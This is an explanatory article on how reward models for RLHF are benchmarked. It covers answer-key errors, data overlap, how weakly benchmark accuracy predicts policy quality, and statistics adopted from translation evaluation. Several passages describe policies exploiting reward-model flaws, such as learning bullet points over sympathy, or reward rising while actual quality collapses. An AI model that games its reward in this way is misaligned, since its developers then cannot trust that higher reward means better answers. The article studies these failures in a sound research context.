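The benchmarks agree about which reward models are broken, but much less about which of the decent ones is best. Malik and colleagues compared 17 reward models on five sets of benchmark scores and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. But they had deliberately trained three of the 17 on reversed labels, and those three did terribly on all five. Without them, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes falls from 0.89 to about 0.46. The other 14 models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on the human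 votes, so there was little variation left to predict.

### Errors in the answer key

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design to find suspicious items. It lists 15 in RewardBench's Chat section, about 4% of the total there. In one, the prompt asks for a brief description of period dramas, but the chosen answer goes on for paragraphs while the rejected one is brief. In another, the rejected answer describes reaching the summit of Everest in the first person, as requested, and the chosen one opens with a disclaimer about being an AI. The labels were based on a gap between two models' overall win rates, and the manual check had no separate rubric for the content.

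Wang guesses that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. The best models passed 95% accuracy by December 2024, so if that is right, any further gains would come from luck or from learning the benchmark's mistakes. In the maths items, the chosen and rejected solutions marked their final answers in different formats, so a reward model could pick the right one from the format alone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds that GPT-4 decided some of the Chat Hard labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. It concludes that RewardBench is "no longer relevant" for the best models.

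RewardBench 2 only partly avoids the problem. For Factuality, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The developers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two LLMs disagreed and spot-checked the rest. This filter can't remove errors that both LLMs make, and it probably removes many of the hard cases. Wang found an item whose chosen answer lacked a word that the prompt required, although the rejected answers contained it. Just over half of the Factuality section also uses wrong answers from models instructed to include subtle errors. Reward models detected these planted errors more reliably than natural ones, so a high Factuality score may overstate how well a model catches real hallucinations.

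Auditors have also checked human votes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines the 8,552 pairs in the test portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset of human preferences. An automatic method flagged 450 pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 labels to be wrong. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. At least two of the three LLMs agreed that 118 labels were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38.

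The range from 38 to 191 is wide partly because the LLMs differed in strictness. Whether a disputed label is an "error" also depends on what the label means. An LLM with better knowledge can show that a label is wrong if the label means that an answer is correct, but if it means that a particular person preferred the answer, the LLM's disagreement shows only that its taste is different. Some of the 38 are surely slips by careless raters, but others may be real preferences that LLMs don't share.

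### Overlap with training data

A benchmark is less informative if a reward model was trained on its items. In 2024 the RewardBench team warned Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in their training data seemed to match prompts in the benchmark. The prompts had got in unintentionally, through a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B had generated both the users' questions and the answers. The team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them.

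A script that looks for shared runs of more than seven words found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts in the 80,000 training pairs, and for 800 in a popular dataset of 700,000 pairs. Each is roughly a quarter of the benchmark. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs from the 80,000 and retrained their two models, the scores rose slightly, from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3, so there is no sign that the overlap had inflated them. Matching prompts don't help much unless the answers and labels match too, and the team suspected that many of the removed pairs reflected different preferences from the benchmark's.

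Developers can also tune a reward model to a public benchmark without training on any of its items. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other people's models than for their own, and they suggest that some developers had optimised for the first version. New prompts solve this only until developers start optimising for the second version too. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that many benchmarks rely on AI-generated data, which is another source of leakage.

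### Benchmarks for narrower jobs

Newer benchmarks test reward models on things that general ones leave out, such as differences in people's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that general benchmarks rely on broad qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, although what people want often depends on who they are. *RMGAP* (2026) also tests whether reward models can handle diverse preferences, but its ethics statement reports that data collection involved no human subjects. Its labels, however consistent, therefore can't directly record different people's preferences.

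Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did much more to validate the labels in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. The benchmark covers the long reports that AI research agents write after searching the web. Its 331 items consist of 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini scored each report against a rubric for its question. The team kept only reports with fairly close scores and similar lengths, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by choosing the longest. Three annotators with PhD-level training then ranked the reports independently. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team dropped items on which the annotators still disagreed.

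LLM judges did far better than conventional reward models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 78.9%, while the best conventional model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 63.8%. The developers discuss the risk of circularity, since LLMs produced the initial labels. People checked those labels, and neither of the two main labelling models was tested. But Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as one of the labelling models, and GPT-4.1, which helped to score some reports at an early stage, had the highest result on pairs (91.9%). It did much worse on sets of three (60.1%), so any advantage was not consistent.

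One item illustrates what these labels mean. Its question is whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation (training on a larger model's output). The rubric has nine criteria worth 18 points in total, with the most points for explaining why distillation works better. The chosen report earned 10 points and the rejected report 6. All three LLM judges whose errors the team analysed preferred the rejected report, which had more recent sources and concrete experimental results. The chosen report cited little more than one older paper and a blog.

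Liu, Zhong and colleagues class this as the judges' error. Of the 52 errors they analysed by hand, 63.5% were of the same type, in which the judge used criteria that weren't in the rubric. But the judges had to compare the reports without seeing the rubric, and a reader who cared about evidence might well have agreed with them. On such items, accuracy measures how well a judge guesses what the rubric's writers considered important, which is not quite the same as how well it recognises a good report.

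### Missing baselines

The conclusions drawn from a benchmark also depend on which systems its developers test. M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, includes pairs of translations that human evaluators had rated. Its developers found that LLMs did nearly perfectly when the ratings were far apart and much worse when they were close. They concluded that difficult cases need "more sophisticated mechanisms", but they had not tested any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the difficult pairs and compared it with the two best LLMs.

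| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi won by six points when translating into Chinese, came within a point of the best in another direction, and lost badly in both directions into English. Its average over all four is 68%, against about 72% for each of the LLMs. If there are about 100 pairs per direction, as the whole-number percentages suggest, even the six-point lead could be luck. The result is still impressive for such a small and old model, but it doesn't show that metrics judge translations better than LLMs do. By 2025 the same metric was barely beating a dummy baseline at ranking translation systems.

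Gehrmann's second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries. The task was to decide whether the article supports everything in its summary. Gehrmann gave several LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same instructions as the human annotators and tested them on 7,793 examples. The LLMs' answers had correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 with the human answers. An older metric, trained on SEAHORSE's training data, reached 0.59.

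That training data gives the metric an advantage that may have little to do with judging summaries, since it could have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. The annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and the best LLM matched their answers 73.9% of the time, so it isn't clear how much room there was to improve. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the examples, which could mean that they made the same mistakes or that they applied the instructions more consistently than people did. Gehrmann acknowledges that flaws in the annotation may explain part of the gap.

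Specialised metrics are worth including as baselines even when they don't outscore reward models. Running CometKiwi takes little compute, and without it M-RewardBench's results can't show whether a task is hard for every scorer or only for the ones tested. But such baselines are available for only a small part of what reward models do. Translation and summarisation have decades of metrics and human ratings, while nobody has a trained metric for whether a chatbot should explain how to build a tattoo gun.

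## Do benchmark scores predict how a trained model turns out?

A developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark accuracy is using that accuracy as a surrogate for the quality of the trained policy, much as translation researchers used BLEU as a surrogate for translation quality. Measuring the policy's quality directly takes a full training run for every reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that this quality also depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of compute, so a bad policy isn't always the result of a bad reward model.

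Several teams have done such runs since 2024. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had real users vote on the trained policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied LLM judges that explain their choices. Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 this way, and *Personalized RewardBench* includes a smaller test.

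The table shows how strongly benchmark accuracy correlated with the outcome. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so the reward model only has to label the pairs. The figures for Wen and colleagues and for *Personalized RewardBench* are Spearman correlations, and the rest are Pearson.

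| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Outcome measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with varying label noise | Best-of-N | Another reward model's score | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another reward model's score | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven standard tests | 0.87 |
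| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine standard tests | 0.72 (calculated from their scores) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 LLM judges | Reinforcement learning | Eight standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | 6 | Best-of-16 | LLM judge with each user's criteria | 0.26 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | The same 6 | PPO | LLM judge with each user's criteria | 0.37 |

Only the 0.87 correlation is high by the thresholds Reiter applied to BLEU, and the three from 0.72 to 0.77 are medium. But most of these correlations come from very few reward models, and some change completely when one or two models are left out.

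### Choosing answers and training a policy

For the best-of-N test, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small model without preference training, write 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from tests of maths, code, general knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores picked better answers, and scores on the benchmark's maths section predicted maths and coding results especially well.

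The test conditions made a high correlation easier to get. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, and the team chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got so many right that the reward model's choice of answer mattered less.

The results with PPO were very different. The team trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tests. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 before PPO training.

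| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking answers, but PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised it to 60.2. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is 0.72, but it falls to −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the three most accurate reward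 models were built on a different model from the policy, and something about the mismatch made PPO work badly. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the policies' scores differed by only 1.2 points, which left almost no difference for the benchmark to predict.

On this evidence, researchers can use RewardBench 2 to identify a broken reward model but not to choose among decent ones for PPO. The original RewardBench and two other benchmarks had the same limitation. Callison-Burch and his colleagues suspected a similar limitation in BLEU, which seemed to give fair comparisons only between translation systems of the same type.

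Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own model family instead of downloading the model. They confirmed the mismatch effect with a second PPO setting, but only for one starting policy. They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any policy that improved and later collapsed.

Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicted results under best-of-N better than it predicted results under PPO. The difference was largest for maths. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with maths results under best-of-N and 0.15 under PPO, where accuracy on safety prompts was a better guide to maths results (0.31). They suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, so a reward model's mistakes on one prompt can't affect the answer to another.

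### The size of the gap between two scores

Accuracy also ignores how far apart a reward model scores two answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy tends to write, so that the rewards have low variance, both the measured reward and the true reward rise slowly during reinforcement learning.

Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt and gives the better one with probability p. Training adjusts a number θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the rewards are r₁ and r₂, the policy's expected reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂. The policy gradient, which is the slope that training follows, is

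p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose one reward model scores the two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, so their accuracy is the same. When p is 0.5, the gradient is 0.25 for the first model and 0.005 for the second. The first gradient is 50 times the second for any value of p.

The gradient also depends on the policy. If the policy gives the better answer only 1% of the time, the gradient is about 0.01 even with rewards of 1 and 0. A reward model may also give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and almost equal scores to another's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore concludes that different starting policies need different reward models, and that a benchmark that ignores the policy can't identify the best reward model for every policy.

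Many training recipes normalise the rewards, which can remove the problem. Subtracting the average is not enough, because it leaves rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 from one reward model and 0.01 and −0.01 from the other. Also dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, as standard GRPO does, turns both pairs into 1 and −1 if the policy samples each answer equally often, so the two reward models give the same gradient. Dividing all rewards by one constant works only if the gaps are too narrow on every prompt. If some are narrow and others wide, the prompts with narrow gaps still have little influence. However, a gap of 0.02 may be noise, and normalising each prompt separately makes it count as much as a real difference.

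Without normalisation, a narrow gap between rewards can also change the final policy. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. If the better answer has reward r₁ and the worse one r₂, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of the better answer by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β = 0.05 and even starting odds, a gap of 1 makes the policy give the better answer practically always, while a gap of 0.02 makes it do so only 60% of the time.

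None of this affects best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. This is probably one reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO.

### Votes from real users

Frick and colleagues also used only the order of the scores. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the answers with nine reward models. For each reward model, they labeled the top-scoring answer as chosen and picked a rejected answer by rank. They used DPO on these pairs to train one policy per reward model, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model. They put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers, and collected votes for six days in September 2024.

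The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, and the untrained Llama scored 1178. On the usual Elo scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of the votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, but within the margin of error. One of the four was trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, and two others were trained with Skywork models that had scored above 92 on RewardBench.

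A reward model's accuracy on PPE's human votes had a correlation of 0.77 with the score of the policy trained with it, while RewardBench accuracy had a negative correlation with that score. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences in RewardBench accuracy may have been mostly luck. Still, the result suggests that RewardBench could no longer rank the best reward models in 2024.

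The team also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots that had written the answers in the vote data. The accuracy of this ranking had almost no correlation with how well the trained model turned out, probably because training depends on scores for single answers. Gehrmann suspects that benchmark scores match the trained model's quality so poorly partly because performance on single answers (segment-level performance) is neglected.

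The idea that a reward model's worst score matters more than its average also comes from PPE. Suppose one reward model is 70% accurate on each of six kinds of prompt, and another is 80% accurate on five kinds but 40% on the sixth. The second has a higher average, 73%, but a policy could exploit its low accuracy on the sixth kind. Frick and colleagues put the scores for the different kinds of prompt on a common scale and tried giving more weight to each reward model's lowest scores. This improved the correlation with the votes for nearly every measure, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Gehrmann takes this as a reason to design leaderboards for finding shortcomings.

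The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. An increase from 0.77 to 0.80 means little with nine policies. DPO also trained each policy on a fixed set of answers, so training had little chance of finding answers that the reward model scores wrongly. An experiment with PPO would be a much better test.

The 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team compared many measures across many domains and highlighted one of the best, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the benchmark's labels and the final votes, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that training and evaluation fail together when both rely on human approval. If these users tend to prefer confident mistakes, a reward model that rewards them will do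 well on the benchmark and produce a popular policy.

### Equal accuracy with different results

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of the variance in measured reward that comes from the true reward. The relation that Wen and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

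accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

On average, d is also the share of any gain in measured reward that is real. An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, so half of the gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% gives d = 0.90. Any two reward models with equal accuracy would produce equally good results.

Wen and colleagues checked this with ten reward models, all built on the same Llama 3 model but trained with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each one in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, and measured how much of the possible gain a policy achieved when it trained on a copy instead of the truth. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results. Stronger selection made the true reward fall with some of them but hardly lowered it with others.

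This setup should have made it easier for accuracy to predict how the trained model turned out, because the reward models shared an architecture and differed only in their training labels. Reward models from different developers probably also differ in their systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

Lai and colleagues compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three benchmarks, and their accuracies never differed by more than 0.6 points. They then used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

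RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both explain their choices, so Lai and colleagues examined the explanations. In an illustrative case, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but its reason is that the answer has bullet points. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write bullet points rather than sympathetic answers. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

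Accuracy alone had a correlation of between 0.22 and 0.38 with policy quality. Counting only items where both the choice and the reason were right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96, but much of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The table shows the other six judges, three at each of two sizes. Some had extra training that rewarded any correct label, and others were rewarded for a correct label only if the reason was sound. The untrained policy scored 53.9.

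| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Right choice and right reason | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on labels | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on labels and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on labels | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on labels and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Among these six, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.81 with the policy's score, and the stricter measure at 0.90. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy correlates at about 0.65 on both, and the stricter measure at 0.81 and 0.92. Checking reasons still looks better, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Missing a collapse is an important failure in a benchmark, but one collapse can't show how often that happens.

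The two trained 8B judges provide the best evidence for checking a judge's reasons. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the judge that had learned from reasons as well as labels scored 2.1 points higher. The results for the 14B judges are less consistent. Training a 14B judge on labels alone made its reasons worse on every benchmark, yet the policy still improved by 0.3 points.

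The same LLM, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote or compiled the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its decisions against human annotators, but a judge that reasons like Gemini may still have an advantage. The reason an LLM states also may not be what determined its choice.

### A correlation from six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* claims that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark faithfully predicts how it will affect a policy's answers. The test behind this claim ranked six reward models, too few to support it. The test used each reward model to select answers from a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and then to train that policy with PPO. An LLM judge scored the results against each user's own criteria.

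The Spearman correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six items, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. A random ranking would score 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Two rival benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14, but a few swapped places in the ranking can produce differences this small.

The results for individual reward models aren't encouraging either. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark and did slightly worse than guessing in one of the three subject areas, but it came second of the six in both best-of-N and PPO. The benchmark did identify the reward model that came first in both.

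*Personalized RewardBench* defends its rankings by pointing out that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs of answers, with a margin of error of about three points. This makes each reward model's accuracy fairly precise, but more pairs can't make the correlation precise when the researchers trained with only six reward models.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve the prediction by adding answers to each prompt. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67. Extra answers also need extra labels, and when the team held the number of annotator comparisons fixed, the benefit for PPO nearly disappeared.

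### Forecasts from the policy's own answers

Another approach is to use the policy itself to make the prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, consider a developer who has changed a reward model, perhaps to stop it from favouring long answers, and wants to know what the change will do. They sample several answers per prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. Their forecast is

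change in a feature ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, new reward − old reward)

Cov is the covariance across the answers to one prompt, and κ is a constant that depends on the training setup. For example, suppose four answers contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The covariance is positive (0.5), so the policy should start to write more headings. If the scores changed by the same amount for every answer, the covariance would be zero and the forecast would be no change.

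Wang and colleagues tested this with eight edited reward models, which assigned different values to features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, and a control that kept the original values. They fixed all their forecasts in advance, then continued training six partly trained policies with each of the nine reward models, for 54 runs. Two edits made answers grow so long that the team excluded them under a rule it had also set in advance. For the other six, the forecast explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. With κ unchanged, it explained 66% for three real upgrades of the reward model.

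Forecasting quality was harder. The team judged quality with two stronger reward models and measured, in every run, how far the original, unedited reward model's scores exceeded theirs. A wide gap suggests that the policy's answers have features that the original reward model overvalues. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits by their effect on this gap almost perfectly (Spearman 0.94). By step 200, the ranking had reversed for the experimental edits, although it held for the real upgrades.

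This is probably because the forecast describes the policy's answers at the start, and training changes them. A developer can sample again from a later checkpoint, which takes far less compute than a full training run for every candidate. But the study measured quality with two reward models, so it doesn't test whether the forecasts would match human readers' opinions.

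## How should agreement with human judgement be calculated?

One bad system can produce nearly all of a correlation. Suppose a metric gives four translation systems scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33, and human judges give them 70, 72, 69 and 71. The correlation is exactly 0, so the metric is no help in choosing among the four. A fifth, much worse system gets 10 from the metric and 40 from the judges. Including it raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric is no better at ranking the first four.

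### Outliers

These are Pearson correlations, which give most weight to the systems furthest from the average. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found the same effect in WMT's 2019 results. The English-German competition had 22 systems, two of them outliers. Without those two, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.81 for BLEU and from 0.92 to −0.01 for YiSi-2, a metric that needs no reference. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati-English system too highly, and leaving it out raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

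The usual way to find outliers is to count standard deviations from the mean, but an outlier changes both of these. In the opening example, the fifth system's human score is only about 2 standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead. For a system with human score s,

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and they discard the system if z is beyond 2.5 in either direction. The median human score in the example is 70 and the median distance from it is 1, so the fifth system has a z of about −20. The rule ignores the metric's scores, because a system that the metric badly misjudges is evidence about the metric.

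Studies of reward models have the same problem. In the RewardBench 2 study, whether the correlation with PPO results was positive or negative depended on including three models trained on reversed labels. But the median rule would have handled this case badly, because most of the 17 policies' scores were so close together that it would have discarded the policy trained with the top-scoring reward model (54.5) and kept one trained with a reversed-label model (56.4). It would be better to report the correlation with and without the deliberately broken models and explain why they were left out.

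Removing outliers also doesn't help when few systems remain. In the 2019 German-English results, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judges on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation over the top four was −1.

### Comparing systems in pairs

Researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, therefore measured how often metrics get this decision right, using 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems:

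pairwise accuracy = pairs that the metric and the judges rank the same way / all pairs

In the opening example, the metric ranks three of the six pairs correctly, or 50%. The terrible system adds four easy pairs and raises the accuracy to 70%, so an outlier still helps the metric, but much less than it does under Pearson correlation. WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) points out that pairwise accuracy is Kendall's tau on a different scale (tau = 2 × accuracy − 1).

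Pairwise accuracy treats every wrong ranking alike, even if the two systems are almost equally good. It also has few possible values. The 2022 English-German data had 14 systems and therefore 91 pairs. The 21 metrics that Thompson and colleagues compared on this data received only 11 distinct scores, and five metrics shared the same score.

Their alternative, soft pairwise accuracy, takes account of how certain each ranking is:

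soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Each p comes from a permutation test. A program randomly decides, for each sentence, whether to swap the two systems' scores. After going through all the sentences, it recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. It does this 1,000 times, and p is the share of trials in which the first system leads by at least as much as it did with the original scores. A p near 0 means the first system is clearly better, a p near 1 means the second is, and 0.5 means no detectable difference.

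| Human p | Metric p | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, neither the annotators nor the metric can separate the systems, so a disagreement about the order hardly matters. On average, the soft version found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. The fourth row is more debatable, because a metric with less random error than the annotators might detect a real difference that they missed, and it would lose credit for it.

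WMT made soft pairwise accuracy its official system-level measure in 2024 and, according to *Hy-MT3*, still used it in 2026.

Soft pairwise accuracy could also help test whether reward-model benchmarks predict the quality of trained policies. Ordinary pairwise accuracy requires a winner for each pair of policies, even if they are as close as those from the nine well-matched reward models in the RewardBench 2 study. The soft version would give about half credit when the benchmark showed a clear difference and the policies showed none. However, a permutation test on one set of results accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Training again with the same reward model could produce a different policy, and researchers would have to repeat the training to measure that variation.

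### Ties between single translations

Two systems almost never have exactly the same average score, but two translations of one sentence often do. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, found ties in the human scores for 53% of such pairs in WMT's 2022 English-German data, mostly because the annotators had found no errors in either translation. None of the versions of Kendall's tau then in use gave a metric credit for predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues do:

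accuracy with ties = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

Suppose annotators give six translations error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, an accuracy of 93%. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It gets only nine pairs right, an accuracy of 60%, because it gives different scores to the four translations that the annotators tied. Yet under three versions of tau that WMT had used, the second metric gets a perfect score and the first gets only 0.78.

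Learned metrics almost never produce exact ties. COMET-22 tied 1.3% of the English-German pairs, while an LLM judge based on GPT-4 tied 70%. To compare them fairly, Deutsch and colleagues count two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and choose the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy on the test data. The best threshold for one year's data may not suit another's. Thresholds didn't carry over between 2021 and 2022, when the share of ties in the Chinese-English data rose from 23% to 41%.

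The resulting accuracies should be compared with a baseline. On the 2022 English-German data, the best metric scored 60.5%, but a dummy metric that labelled every pair a tie scored 53.4%.

Most reward-model benchmarks can't use this method because they have no pairs labelled as equally good. Without tied labels, predicting a tie can never raise the accuracy, so the best threshold is always zero. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 is a partial exception because each question has several right answers.

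But LLM judges that give whole-number ratings can produce ties, and a benchmark needs a rule for scoring them. Consider a judge that rates all four answers to every prompt 10 out of 10. It would score 100% if a tie for first place counted as correct, 0% if it counted as wrong, and 25% if the credit were split among the tied answers. Only splitting the credit gives this judge the same score as random guessing, which is the right score because its ratings don't distinguish between the answers.

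### The size of the difference

WMT used accuracy with ties for single translations from 2023 to 2025, then replaced it in 2026 with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, designed PDP to take account of how much better one translation is. For every pair of translations of the same text, let Δm be the difference between their metric scores and Δh the difference between their human scores. Counting each pair in both orders makes the average differences zero, so the formula simplifies to

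PDP = Σ(Δm × Δh) / √(ΣΔm² × ΣΔh²)

with the sums running over the pairs from all texts together. Suppose there are two pairs, and people prefer the first translation by 20 points in one and by 1 point in the other. Metric A's differences are 4 and −0.2, and metric B's are −0.2 and 4. Each metric ranks one pair correctly, so both have an accuracy of 50%. But A is right about the difference that matters and has a PDP of 0.995, while B has a PDP of 0.

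The main evidence for PDP comes from a metric deliberately limited to reading the translation without its source or reference, so it can detect clumsy wording but cannot check the meaning. On WMT's 2024 English-German data, accuracy with ties ranked this metric sixth of 26, ahead of COMET-22. PDP ranked it 16th and COMET-22 seventh. Dilanni and Deutsch also treated extra rounds of human annotation as metrics. On the 2023 English-German data, these rounds ranked first and second under PDP, but fifth and eighth under accuracy with ties.

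PDP is still a Pearson correlation, so a single extreme score can distort it. WMT had stopped using Pearson to compare systems partly for that reason. Dilanni and Deutsch accept this sensitivity because researchers can find and limit extreme scores, whereas random noise is always present and PDP handles it well.

The switch to PDP makes it harder to interpret the LLM judges' progress on single texts. The LLM judge listed for 2025 was behind chrF, and the one for 2026 was well ahead. The switch could explain some of that change, but probably not much, because on the 2024 data it moved an LLM judge from seventh to ninth and chrF from 22nd to 21st.

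### Reporting the settings

All of these calculations assume that a metric gives the same text the same score each time. sacreBLEU, released in 2018, is the standard software for ensuring this with BLEU. Learned metrics have more settings that can change a score. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the same English-Chinese translations with COMET-22 and got 0.911 with an old version of the software and 0.862 with a newer one. Running the model with 8-bit numbers raised the average English-German score from 0.822 to 0.852, which would look like an improvement in the translations to anyone who saw only the scores. But it cut the model's pairwise accuracy from 0.885 to 0.385.

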